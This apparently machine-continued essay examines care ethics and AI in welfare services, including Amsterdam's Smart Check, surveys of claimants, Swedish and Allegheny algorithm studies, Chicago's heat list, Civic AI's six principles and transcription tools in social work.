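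If the city's figures are right and it went back to its old method unchanged after stopping Smart Check, more honest applicants would be investigated than under Smart Check. A woman might reasonably prefer a model with a small bias against women if it made her less likely to be wrongly investigated than the old method did. Someone else might reject the model on principle, because the city would knowingly be putting women at higher risk of wrongful investigation than men. Fairness scores make this disagreement more precise but do not resolve it.

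Some critics objected to the project itself. The Pulitzer Center quotes Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, as seeing "unfixable problems" in using the algorithm "on real people". Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, hoped it would make the service more efficient and remove bias. Better results could have shown that de Koning was right about bias, but they would not have answered de Zwart's objection.

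Claimants' complaints also divide in this way. Equal error rates would resolve a complaint that officials wrongly investigate women more often than men, but not the complaint of Ceylan, the Rotterdam claimant who objected to the amount of checking and to officials going through people's laundry baskets. Those searches could continue even if the model had equal error rates in every group, and she would still not know what information the municipality held about her.

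Amsterdam sent flagged applications to its enforcement staff. If an applicant had misread the form, or had left out a bank statement because she was ill, the first person to review her case would therefore be looking for wrongdoing. The city could instead have sent her application to an adviser who would call and help her complete it, and every fairness score would have stayed the same.

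## Surveys, experiments and statistical tests

Finding out whether applicants would rather hear from an adviser than from an enforcement officer requires asking them, because fairness scores don't measure this. Researchers have now asked large numbers of applicants similar questions. Other researchers have used experiments and statistical comparisons to test whether caseworkers' judgement makes decisions fairer and whether seeing a caseworker more often improves people's lives.

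### Trading accuracy for speed

Governments often justify using AI for benefit claims by saying it is faster, but it may also wrongly reject more people. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how much accuracy they would give up for speed. In the first of three studies, 987 Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, imagined that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide a claim. They considered AI programs that were one to six weeks faster but made 5 to 30 per cent more false rejections. For each program, they rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

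On average, participants accepted an increase of 2.4 percentage points in false rejections for a decision one week sooner. In the second study, 1,462 people in Britain answered similar questions about Universal Credit, which 48 per cent of them received. They accepted an increase of 5 points for each week saved. At that rate, they would accept 50 more wrongful refusals among 1,000 valid claims if the office decided every claim a week sooner.

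Claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the American study and 5.7 in the British one. The British gap is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. But the overall average in an ordinary opinion poll would largely obscure even a big gap. If claimants make up a fifth of a sample and score 5.9 points lower than everyone else, the overall average is 4.7 points above the claimants' average and only 1.2 points below everyone else's.

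In the third study, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave about 9 per cent less weight to accuracy than other people did, and about half as much weight to speed, so the study did not find that they were more worried about wrongful refusals. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about things the choices left out. They might want to explain themselves to a person, as a care ethicist would expect, or want written reasons, or distrust the agency. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it supports asking claimants what they want but does not favour either care or rules.

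The British study also tested whether a right of appeal would reassure people. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that claimants could appeal to a public servant. These participants believed it, but they were not significantly more willing to accept the AI.

About half the people in each study answered as they thought the other group would. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the first study and by 4.2 points in Britain, even though participants in Britain earned 3p for each answer within five points of the other group's average. Having claimed other benefits in the past, knowing a claimant or expecting to claim soon made no detectable difference. Claimants underestimated other people's willingness by 4.8 points in the first study but made no significant error in Britain.

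The choices were hypothetical, and the online panel left out people who cannot use a computer. The wording was also ambiguous. If officials wrongly reject 30 per cent of valid claims, "5 per cent more" could mean 31.5 per cent or 35 per cent. The researchers assumed the larger increase in their calculations, but some participants may have assumed the smaller one.

### A poll at an Oxford conference

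The Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) reports much stronger support for human contact. At the Oxford event, 61 attendees voted on statements about AI and community care. One was that government services should always let people reach a human being, even if AI does most of the work. Of those who voted on it, 97 per cent agreed and nobody disagreed. When Dong and colleagues described an AI that was as fast and accurate as an official, the average British answer was 45.4 out of 100, only slightly on the official's side. Both results could be right, because someone may accept an automated decision and still want to be able to phone a person about it.

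The 97 per cent figure is weak evidence of what the public wants. Attendees cast 551 votes on 20 statements, or about 28 per statement, so the figure probably represents around 30 people. Even if they had been a random sample, the true level of support could plausibly have been between about 83 and 99 per cent.

The conference attendees were not a random sample, and a bigger audience would not have fixed this. Suppose 70 per cent of the public agree with a statement, and people who agree are five times as likely to attend. About 92 per cent of attendees will then agree, whether 60 people come or 10,000. People who struggle to reach a benefits office are also unlikely to spend a day at a conference about AI.

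Agreeing that people should be able to reach someone also requires no sacrifice. Attendees were more divided about offering imperfect AI tools to families caring for someone with a serious illness, which 49 per cent supported and 35 per cent opposed. Software sorted most of the voters into three groups of people with similar opinions. Support for offering the tools was 94 per cent in the largest group, 15 per cent in another and zero in the smallest, which had eight members. A poll like this is useful for finding disagreements worth discussing, but it does not show how common each view is among people who did not attend.

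### The same five families in Belgium

Researchers can test whether discretion leads to unequal treatment by giving many offices the same case. Belgium's 581 local welfare centres decide for themselves whether to top up national benefits. For *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Harmonization in Multi-Level Governance Welfare Practices*, Petroons, Brotcorne and colleagues (2025) asked the centres how they would treat five invented households, and 344 took part. One case was Fatima, an unemployed mother of three with about €6,500 in savings and a grown-up son who earned an irregular income. About half the centres would have given her nothing, while more than a quarter would have paid her every month.

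Many centres used REDI, a rule-based calculator that compares a household's income with the cost of a decent minimum standard of living. It put Fatima's shortfall at €1,572 a month. Petroons and colleagues found that centres agreed more often about monthly payments once they used REDI. For Anne, a student with psychiatric bills, the share that would pay monthly rose from 56 to 78 per cent. But centres still disagreed about amounts, partly because they set their own rules for counting savings, debts and children's earnings. Valerie, a mother of four, would have received an average of €428 from centres with REDI and €197 from those without it. Her calculated shortfall was €1,424.

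These results support shared rules, since people in the same position should not get different support because of where they live. They are weaker evidence for the software, because the federal government temporarily reimbursed the extra support if centres used REDI, which may have made some centres more generous. Also, one representative answered for each centre and may not have known how colleagues would decide.

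### Swedish caseworkers and the algorithm

Sweden's employment service uses an algorithm to estimate each jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. The algorithm recommends that people with good prospects search on their own and that others join a programme, such as coaching or training. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the estimate, and they can usually depart from the recommendation. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) analysed 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022.

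Jobseekers booked a time for a remote meeting and got whichever caseworker the service allocated to that slot. Caseworkers who often overruled the algorithm therefore saw much the same mix of people as those who rarely did, so differences in results probably came from the caseworkers' decisions. On average, caseworkers departed from the algorithm's recommendation in 13.5 per cent of cases.

Rambjer measured attention to need by the employment rate of jobseekers left to search alone, who should do well if programmes go to those with the worst prospects. With the same number of programme places, this rate was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers than it would have been under the algorithm. Only a fifth of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. Departures from the algorithm also appeared to reduce full-time employment among all jobseekers by about 1.4 percentage points after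 six months, though the effect after a year was not statistically significant.

The effect on equality was mixed. This table gives the share of each group sent to a programme.

| Group | Algorithm's recommendation | Caseworkers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 16.1% | 15.3% |
| Natives | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| Women | 9.7% | 12.3% |
| Men | 8.4% | 14.3% |

Caseworkers cut the algorithm's gap between immigrants and natives from 9.5 points to 2.6, mostly by sending more natives to programmes. Rambjer considers this fairer because the algorithm's gap was larger than the groups' different job prospects justified. The algorithm had also recommended women slightly more often than men, but women now got fewer places, which Rambjer considers a new bias. The extra places did not help natives, since their employment fell slightly where caseworkers departed from the algorithm more often.

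The caseworkers knew some things the algorithm missed. When they excused people from job search assistance because they expected them to find work anyway, those people found work 6.8 percentage points more often than the estimated average for all jobseekers. This agrees with the Flemish evidence that counsellors have useful information, but it also shows that having such information about some people does not guarantee better decisions overall.

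The study supports following rules more closely in this service, but it is a poor test of care because caseworkers met people remotely, did not coach them and usually did not see the same person again. It also excluded people who had to use a local office because they lacked an electronic ID or needed a translator, and discretion might have helped them more.

### Allegheny County's screening tool

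Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each child's risk of later removal from home. According to a survey cited by Saxena and Guha, 26 American states had by 2021 considered using predictive analytics in child welfare.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool scored as high risk. They concluded that workers had reduced the tool's racial disparities. The county then told them that it used different data for its own analysis. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with the county's dataset.

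| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 points |
| Workers with the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| Tool alone, new data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool, new data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The main result held in the new data, but the accuracy comparison reversed. The tool was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original data and 2 points less accurate in the new data, so Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is meaningful, because an investigation can itself change whether a child enters foster care, and workers were not trying to predict that outcome.

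This research compares workers' decisions with those of a fully automated system that the county never used, though people often cite it as evidence that human judgement removes unfairness. Before the county introduced the tool, workers investigated 50.5 per cent of Black children and 42.7 per cent of white children, a gap of 7.8 percentage points. The gap hardly changed afterwards, at 7.1 points. The automated system would also have investigated about 59 per cent of these children, compared with the workers' 47 per cent, and a stricter cut-off might have produced a different gap. Unequal investigation rates alone don't prove unfairness either, because the groups may face different levels of risk.

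In an earlier Allegheny study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) looked at how workers responded to the tool's recommendations. They found no sign that workers followed or overrode the recommendations in a way that added to existing racial injustice.

### A randomised trial of a similar tool

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a later randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in another American county that used a similar tool from the same group of developers. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report, and for a random selection of families they could also consult a risk score, which they were free to ignore.

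Children had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries when teams could see the score. Teams investigated about the same share of families as before, but they chose different ones, and not simply those with the highest scores. Meeting notes suggest that they paid more attention to family structure and to recent changes in a child's life. The score summarised records that staff would otherwise have searched themselves, which may have left more time to discuss the current report.

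Teams with the tool also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, without a detectable rise in harm. Only 4 per cent of the children were Black, so that finding is less certain. Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they had to simulate full automation because the law did not allow them to test it. The trial was part of a research programme led by people who build such tools, though the researchers registered their plans in advance.

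This is the best evidence in this field that a prediction can help staff notice a child in danger. It supports combining judgement with a shared source of information. The Swedish caseworkers also had both, but they decided alone after one remote meeting. The American teams discussed each case and had details from the caller that the algorithm lacked. These differences might explain the opposite results, though nobody has tested the two arrangements side by side.

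### More meetings with caseworkers

If care depends on continuing contact, extra meetings should help. In *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Early Meetings and Activation*, Maibom, Rosholm and Svarer (2017) analysed three Danish trials with 4,730 people who lost their jobs in 2008. Job centres gave extra attention to people born in the second half of any month and treated the others as usual. The extra attention was an individual meeting every fortnight for 13 weeks in one region, a weekly group meeting in another, and compulsory activity, mostly training, from week 14 in a third.

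The individual meetings worked best. Over the next four and a half years, people who were offered them spent about 7.4 more weeks in work, an increase of nearly 6 per cent. The government gained up to €4,500 per person. The result was statistically significant for about four years but narrowly missed the usual threshold by the end. People attended about five more meetings than usual in the first year, each lasting 15 to 30 minutes, which added at most about two and a half hours of contact. The effects of group meetings and compulsory activity were positive but not statistically significant.

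*To meet or not to meet that is the question* (2014), based on Danish records, reports that unemployed people find jobs faster in the week of a meeting with a caseworker and for some weeks afterwards. Caseworkers used these meetings to give advice, check job searches and impose sanctions, so the result does not prove that care works. People may have found work because someone helped them or because they wanted the appointments to stop.

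Other trials suggest that pressure matters. Maibom and colleagues describe a Swedish experiment in which an invitation to a meeting raised the job-finding rate by 46 per cent before the meeting took place, when no one had yet given any advice. Graversen and van Ours, in *How a Mandatory Activation Program Reduces Unemployment Durations*, studied a Danish trial of a compulsory programme. Participants found jobs faster, especially those who lived further away, but the jobs were no better. The researchers concluded that such programmes work mainly because people dislike them.

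Leaving unemployment is not always a success either. Maibom and colleagues cite research on a 1996 British reform that introduced frequent job-search checks. More people stopped claiming unemployment benefit, but mainly because they moved to incapacity benefits. All these studies measure efficiency well, but they cannot show whether anyone felt cared for.

### Measuring responsiveness

An office can count meetings, missed appointments and job starts without asking claimants anything. Responsiveness, in Tronto's sense, is much harder to judge from records. Two women could have identical files showing five meetings and then a job, even though one got advice she had asked for and the other took a bad job to escape the questions.

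Saikkonen and Choroszewicz point out that welfare systems often define "need" poorly and have largely relied on experts to define it. In the Swedish study, need meant a low chance of finding work, but a jobseeker might say she needed childcare.

The Swedish records also include 195 people who were excused from job search assistance because they had declined it. Their employment rate was 32 percentage points below the estimated average for all jobseekers. By the study's measures, caseworkers who accepted these refusals performed badly. A care ethicist would want to know why people refused and whether the caseworker offered something more suitable, neither of which can be inferred from the employment rate.

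Managers cannot reliably fill this gap by imagining themselves as claimants. Dong and colleagues found that non-claimants misjudged claimants even when accuracy earned them money. Asking recipients has problems too. A claimant may praise an official because he can stop her payments, or be satisfied with poor help because she expected worse. In child protection, a baby cannot answer, and a parent may resent an investigation that protects the child. Families whom the American teams decided not to investigate often did not know that anyone had reported them.

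A better trial could separate the effects of help from those of pressure. Some jobseekers would get extra meetings with an adviser who could not report them, others would get the same number with an official who could impose sanctions, and the rest would get the usual service. An interviewer from outside the office would ask everyone at the start what they needed, and months later whether they had got it.

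## Proposals for designing public AI on care ethics

The people who design a system can choose whether its risk scores lead to offers of help or to threats. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, based the earliest of the main proposals for care-based AI on this choice. In a 2019 article on predictive policing, he contrasted "models of threat", which treat people with high scores as dangers to manage, with an "ethics of care", which uses similar data to find people who need support. Later proposals deal more with how developers build a system and who controls it.

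### Two programmes in Chicago

Chicago tried both approaches to gun violence at about the same time. From 2012 its police used a Strategic Subject List, which officers called the heat list. An algorithm weighed 48 factors, such as a person's arrests, gang affiliations and experience as a victim of crime, and also took account of people arrested with them. The early list scored more than 398,000 people on a scale that went up to 500, and put about 1,400 at high risk of being "involved in violence", which could mean shooting someone or being shot. Of the 258 people with the top score, police had previously arrested only 48 per cent for a gun crime.

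Officers visited some high scorers to warn them the police were watching, and after a violent crime they brought in people from the list for questioning. Many officers did not know how the algorithm worked and assumed that everyone on the list was violent, so a man listed because he had been shot could get the same warning as a gunman. The department said officers visited to offer services for leaving gangs, but Asaro found it unclear what those services were. The research organisation RAND found that the list had no detectable effect on gun violence among the people on it or in their communities, but that the people on it became more likely to be arrested.

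Asaro's example of care is One Summer Plus, which in 2012 gave more than 700 people aged 14 to 21 a minimum-wage job for 25 hours a week over eight weeks. The city took applications at 13 schools in violent, low-income neighbourhoods. In the previous year, the applicants had missed an average of six weeks of school, and police had arrested about a fifth of them. The University of Chicago Crime Lab found that participants had 51 per cent fewer arrests for violence than a control group. Later research put the reduction at 43 per cent. Alcorn (2023) credits the Crime Lab's research with helping to expand job opportunities for young people. John Jay REC's *Reducing Violence Without Police* (2020), a review of research, also found that giving young people structure and opportunities reduces their involvement in violent crime.

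The trial is good evidence for summer jobs but weak evidence for care-based AI, because the programme made little use of prediction. The city mainly chose schools and didn't need a sophisticated model to rank the pupils. The two programmes also dealt with different people, since the teenagers had applied for a job while the heat list came from arrest records. No trial randomly assigned the list's high scorers to either job offers or police visits.

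Asaro's proposal would still change how an agency designs a system, because the agency would first decide what it could offer people and only then which data it needed to find them. By this reasoning, Amsterdam should have decided whether an adviser or an investigator would handle flagged applications before anyone built a model to flag them. Results for America describes such a change in Chicago's response to drug use, where police refer people to a treatment provider instead of arresting them. But the offer comes through a police officer, so people may not feel free to refuse it.

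Asaro acknowledges the criticism that people who follow care ethics ask what is best in the circumstances but not what is right. For example, an officer could be considerate throughout a visit to someone who should never have been on a police list.

### Responsibility at every stage of development

Asaro concentrates on what happens after a prediction, while the "feminist data ethics of care" that Joanne Gray and Alice Witt proposed in 2021 covers everyone involved in producing and using machine learning. According to Cotton and Tatar's *Caring Trouble and Musical AI* (2023), Gray and Witt argue that vague ideas of AI ethics allow responsibility to fail systematically and so reinforce the unequal power of men and women. Their five principles are that a diverse range of people should take part, developers should examine how their own social position affects their work, people should remain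 in the foreground at every stage, organisations should implement accountability and transparency measures, and everyone involved should share responsibility fairly.

Under these principles, a review of the model that flags requests for Universal Credit advances would also consider the employees whose refusals train it, because they help to build it. A reviewer would ask how much time they had for each decision and whether anyone told them that their refusals would become training data. The agency could not then blame them alone if the next version repeated their mistakes.

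Cotton and Tatar used the principles to examine Holly+, a model of the singer Holly Herndon's voice. Herndon had set up an organisation whose members would share decisions about the model. Cotton and Tatar concluded that the members could govern the use of artworks made with the model, but that Herndon and her technical partners had already settled its design. A benefits agency could similarly let a panel of claimants comment on a system they have no power to reject.

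The principles are more useful for finding such gaps than for deciding whether a system is acceptable. They don't specify how diverse or transparent a project must be, and a diverse, open team could still build a tool that cuts benefits unfairly.

### Civic AI's six principles

Civic AI offers institutions more specific rules. Its founders are Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Green, research director at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. *6-Pack of Care* (Tang and Green, 2025) presents it as an alternative to AI that maximises a single outcome, such as the time people spend on a social network.

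Tang bases the case for care ethics on AI's speed. According to the manifesto on Civic AI's website, AI may come to work thousands of times faster than people do. Overseers would then be unable to stop harm in time, and the gap between a rule's wording and its purpose could widen in unforeseen ways. Tang argues that care ethics copes better because it starts from an unequal relationship, like that between a gardener and slow-growing plants. This argument only partly fits welfare. A benefits office has power over a claimant mainly because it controls her income, and it would have that power however slow its software was.

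Civic AI turns each principle into a question that an institution must answer, and the project suggests mechanisms for putting the principles into practice.

| Principle | Tronto's phase | Question for the institution | Suggested mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Caring about | What do people closest to the problem see that the institution misses? | Maps of where opposing groups agree |
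| Responsibility | Taking care of | Who is accountable, and what happens if they fail? | Contracts with deadlines and money held in escrow |
| Competence | Care-giving | Does the system work in practice, and can it fail safely? | Audits and automatic cut-outs |
| Responsiveness | Care-receiving | Can affected people contest a result and force a repair? | Tests written by the community |
| Solidarity | Caring with | Do the rules reward cooperation and let people leave? | Data that people can take to another provider |
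| Symbiosis | None | Does the system stay local, limited and easy to end? | Resource caps and expiry dates |

The first five principles keep the moral qualities that Tronto attached to her phases but often replace the individual recipient with a community. Tronto's carer has to find out whether the help worked for the person who received it. Civic AI relies heavily on tools such as Weval, a website where communities write tests based on their own experience of AI. Developers can run these tests on each new model. The tests are a good way to catch harms that many people suffer, but a claimant with a rare problem may not belong to any community that has written a test for it.

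Attentiveness changes in a similar way. Polis, the software Tang used in Taiwan, shows people one another's statements and lets them agree or disagree but not reply. It groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that have support across the groups. One way to score a statement is to multiply the groups' levels of agreement. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. If 90 per cent of the large group and 10 per cent of the small one support a statement, it has 82 per cent support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement with 60 per cent support in each group scores 0.36.

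This method prevents a majority from outvoting everyone else, but it can give a low score to a need that only a minority recognises. If the 100 people have lived in homeless hostels and 90 per cent of them want an exemption that only 10 per cent of the others support, their proposal also scores 0.09. Civic AI's manifesto says that such algorithms give extra weight to small, coherent groups, which may help. But a legal exemption protects people more reliably, because it does not depend on how others vote.

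The sixth principle, symbiosis, has no counterpart among Tronto's phases. Tang uses the Japanese word *kami*, the guardian spirit of a particular place, for a small AI system that serves one community. The Living Library's *Civic AI* reproduces the project's aim that a community should be able to "own, inspect, correct, and switch off" such systems. According to the manifesto, AI systems will not naturally stay small, so people must impose resource caps, expiry dates and agreements not to expand. Any change of purpose would need new democratic approval. The systems would follow shared rules, and a national system would step in only where a local one could not solve the problem.

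Local control over welfare needs limits. Belgium's local welfare centres, for example, gave very different answers about the same fictional families. A town could reasonably choose which languages its assistant uses, but not who is entitled to a national benefit.

Claimants also lack the freedom to leave, which Civic AI's account of solidarity partly depends on. Tang and Green discuss phone customers, who can keep their number when they change company. Tang argues that a monopoly has no incentive to pay attention to people who cannot switch. A benefits office is always a monopoly for its claimants, so they need a right of appeal to give it the incentive that competition gives companies.

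Civic AI acknowledges that its translation of care ethics is imperfect in places, since bounded systems can become insular and local ones can fragment. It does not require AI to feel care. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* describes the approach as an addition to existing safeguards. The manifesto adds, following Tronto, that care is a workable political ideal only where institutions already guarantee rights and justice.

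### Taiwan's deliberation on scam advertisements

Civic AI's main practical example comes from Taiwan, where fake videos of well-known people were promoting investment scams in 2024. Organisers sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people and let anyone help set the agenda through Polis. They then selected 447 people who matched the country's demographics to meet online in 44 groups of about ten. Software transcribed the discussions, and language models combined the proposals, which included making platforms jointly liable for everything a victim lost. More than 85 per cent of participants backed the final package, and the legislature passed amendments within months. Tang told the Civic AI conference in March 2026 that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94 per cent within a year.

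The case is good evidence that several hundred ordinary citizens can agree on detailed rules quickly enough for a legislature to use them, but much weaker evidence that deliberation reduced the scams. Taiwan's new requirement that social media advertisers prove their identity might have worked equally well if ministers had written it alone. No comparison group deliberated without AI, so the software may have saved the organisers time without improving the decisions.

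The deliberation also did not test the six principles. Tang says the principles began as questions raised by the response to the scams, so they partly describe what the organisers had already done. An independent test would apply them to a new system and compare the results with those of an ordinary public consultation.

Benefits are also a harder subject for a panel than scam advertisements. Few people defend scam advertisements, and the new duties fell mostly on platforms. Stricter checks on claimants, however, may appeal to people who will never face them. A representative panel would include few of those most affected. If 5 per cent of adults receive a benefit, about 22 of 447 participants would, or one for every two tables. An agency would have to invite many more claimants than a representative sample would include, and perhaps let them meet separately first.

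Civic AI's manifesto describes a Californian exercise that is closer to everyday administration. Over ten weeks, more than 1,400 state employees produced over 2,600 ideas for making government more efficient. The manifesto reports that the ideas informed executive action, but their number does not show whether any service improved.

### Wealth-care and care-washing

Tronto gave the first keynote at the March 2026 conference, according to the programme in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI Conference*. Tang, who spoke next, reported that Tronto ended by asking, "Can Civic AI resist the demands of wealth-care?" "Wealth-care" is a play on "healthcare" and means a politics that looks after wealth before people.

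Tang replied with the results of an online exercise from that week. On a platform called Habermolt, people taught AI agents their views, and hundreds of these agents then deliberated with one another. The agents converged on treating computing power as a public utility, making AI open source and letting people move their data between services. A government could adopt these policies, but it would still need the money and the votes. The people behind the agents also might not have accepted the same compromise in person.

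In a benefits office, wealth-care may take the form of a contract. A supplier paid for each conversation earns more if claimants have to repeat their questions. An agency that measures success by the fall in phone calls looks better when people give up. Tronto's question therefore matters for design, because someone has to check who gains when the system fails.

In *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?* (July 2026), Green warns that companies may use the language of care for their own ends. She uses "care-washing" for products that appear to show concern for people's wellbeing and dignity but disguise uncaring conduct that benefits the company. She points to an OpenAI policy paper that recommends helping displaced workers into care jobs, and to Anthropic's wish for its model Claude to act from genuine care, but leaves open whether such language reflects real concern. She also fears that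 people who believe software can care will come to see human contact as optional, and that governments will give caregivers fewer resources.

Green wants minimum standards, independent oversight and a central role for people who give and receive care. In the 2025 discussion with Tang, she described the worry that a person at home might get one visit a day instead of two because an AI system was there. Her warning also applies to public agencies. A benefits agency would be care-washing if it gave a chatbot a friendly name and a sympathetic tone while closing the phone line claimants relied on.

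### An assistant for benefit questions

Suppose a national agency wants a language model to help answer claimants' written questions. The model would find the relevant official guidance and draft a reply. It could read a claimant's next appointment and payment date, but it could not change her record, decide her claim or give her a risk score. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI built a similar tool, Dedicate, for family carers. It draws on information from support organisations and declines questions on other subjects. When Tang asked it what equipment to bring to a podcast, it replied that it did not know.

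The following requirements apply Tronto's five phases, and Civic AI's sixth principle, to the invented assistant.

| Phase or principle | Requirement | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Raise facts that could change the answer, and recognise emergencies | Claimants and advisers write questions that each omit a decisive fact | Accurate replies to people who still miss money they are owed |
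| Taking care of | A named team deals with each wrong answer | Trace a sample of complaints to the people who resolved them | The agency and the supplier blame each other |
| Care-giving | Correct answers that cite the rule, and a clear refusal when unsure | Independent advisers mark answers without knowing whether staff or software wrote them | Confident errors, or referrals to services that have no capacity |
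| Care-receiving | An easy way to report that an answer did not help and to reach a person | An outside interviewer contacts a random sample two weeks later, including people who gave up | High ratings alongside missed deadlines |
| Caring with | Equally good help by phone, in person and in other languages | Ask the same questions through every channel | The agency cuts other channels after the launch |
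| Symbiosis | An expiry date, and no new purpose without new approval | Switch the assistant off for a day | Staff can no longer manage without it |

Civic AI proposes public measures that fit the first three rows: the affected groups missing from the record, the share of its promises an institution keeps, and the share of audited decisions that stay within agreed limits.

The case of the 29-year-old woman who had left supported homeless accommodation illustrates the first requirement. If she asked how much rent support a single person of her age could get, the lower rate would be an accurate general answer. An attentive assistant would also list the exceptions, including time in a hostel, and explain how to claim one. She could then recognise her own situation without describing it, which would also help the agency respect data minimisation, the first of the legal minimums.

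A statute should forbid the agency from passing what claimants say in these conversations to fraud investigators, even if a large majority of a citizens' panel votes to allow it. A claimant such as Anna might mention that her boyfriend is staying with her. Without the ban, claimants would have the same reason to keep quiet as in Rotterdam. The ban would let some fraud go unnoticed, but investigators would keep their existing powers.

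Responsibility also needs legal backing. If the assistant wrongly tells a claimant that he need not report a new job, he may have to repay several months of benefits. A promise to treat such cases kindly would depend on the manager in charge, so the law should make the agency bear the loss when a claimant reasonably relied on the assistant's answer. Any decision about his claim should still come from an official who can give reasons for it and has the authority to change it.

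Testing competence takes larger samples than an agency might expect. Suppose independent advisers mark 300 answers and find no mistake that would cost a claimant money. The true rate of such mistakes could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent, because a system with that rate would show none in a sample of 300 about one time in 20. At 50,000 questions a month, that rate would mean 500 costly answers. Finding no such mistakes in 3,000 answers would reduce the plausible maximum to about 50 a month. The agency should mark its employees' answers in the same way, so that claimants can tell whether the assistant makes more mistakes than the service it replaces.

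Correct advice can also be useless if the person can't act on it. Green described someone who asked an AI system how to help a person up after a fall. The system advised calling an ambulance, but none was available. The benefits assistant should therefore refer people only to services that have confirmed they can take them, and the agency should check whether those people reached the service.

Claimants' ratings are a poor test of responsiveness. Tang argues that training a chatbot on individual ratings encourages flattery, and a claimant may well give the top rating to an assistant that wrongly tells her she qualifies. Civic AI would train models on feedback from groups that usually disagree, but an answer that both groups like can still get the benefit rules wrong. An interviewer who calls two weeks later can find out whether the claimant got the money, and an adviser can check whether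 she was entitled to it.

At a minimum, the assistant must protect the right to appeal to an independent tribunal, which a feedback button cannot replace. If someone writes that her payment is wrong, the assistant should immediately offer to lodge a formal challenge and give her a dated receipt. The Universal Credit journal has no option to lodge a formal challenge.

The fifth phase, caring with, requires help that people can count on. Nearly everyone who voted on the question at the March 2026 conference agreed that people should always be able to reach a human. A legal right to do so would need a limit on waiting time, or an agency could satisfy it with a two-hour queue. Equality law would also have to guarantee another way to get help for people who cannot use the assistant because of a disability.

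The symbiosis test would check that payments and appeals continue while the assistant is off. If managers later wanted to use the assistant to rank claims or predict fraud, the law should require a separate legal basis and a new assessment. Otherwise, the agency could gradually turn an advice tool into an investigative one.

### Could the principles rule a system out?

Tang calls the six principles a minimum standard and says a system that fails any of them is not ready to serve a democratic community. Civic AI's measures come with thresholds, so a system can in principle fail them. But an agency that sets its own thresholds can choose ones it expects to meet, and a failed test changes nothing unless somebody has the power to stop the project.

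Robodebt would have failed these principles, but it was also condemned under administrative law, on simpler grounds. Much of Civic AI consists of audits, enforceable promises, appeals, public deliberation and the freedom to change supplier. An agency could adopt all of these for the sake of accountability and participation, without any theory of care.

Care ethics adds more when a system is lawful, accurate and popular. If Chicago's police had published the heat list's method, removed any racial bias and won the approval of a citizens' assembly, common standards of accountability and participation would give little reason to reject the list. Asaro's approach would still give reason to reject it if the police had only a warning to offer the people on it. An accurate and well-audited benefits assistant would fail the test of care-receiving if it replaced the only official some claimants spoke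 to and those claimants said they no longer got the help they needed.

Those conclusions depend on whom the system is supposed to care for. A fraud investigator who reads every message is attentive, and may believe he is protecting the public. Civic AI's aim of "relational health" does not determine whose interests should come first when taxpayers distrust claimants. Anyone who uses the principles to reject a system has to answer that question first, and the answer will often depend on what they think claimants are owed as a matter of justice.

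An agency could give the principles more force by deciding before a trial what would make it cancel the assistant. It might do so if the assistant made serious errors more often than staff, if fewer claimants could reach a person within a day, or if the fraud team received any conversation without legal authority. A body that includes claimants and has no stake in the savings should make the decision, because managers who have promised those savings have a reason to dismiss a failure as temporary.

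## Pilots of language-model tools in social work

The main argument for using language models in social work is also that they will save staff time. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate new text. AI transcription tools have spread fastest. They record a conversation, transcribe it and draft the case note or assessment that a social worker would otherwise type. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* quotes a claim by Keir Starmer, then prime minister, that AI tools could "almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork". Supporters hope that workers will spend the saved time with families.

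There is fair evidence that the tools save time, though most of it comes from staff estimates. The evidence that the saved time goes to families is much weaker.

### What British social workers reported

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies how AI affects society, published *Scribe and prejudice?* in February 2026. The fieldwork covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation. Oliver Bruff, a researcher on the project, presented the findings on publication day at a webinar transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The team did 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used AI transcription tools, and the rest with senior managers and experts who develop or evaluate the tools. The sample did not include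 people who receive care.

Some social workers said the tools halved the time they spent producing documents, which saved several hours a week. Others saved two or three minutes at a time. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to look at a laptop. One used the time she saved to message children about ordinary things, such as their day at school, in addition to the contact the law required.

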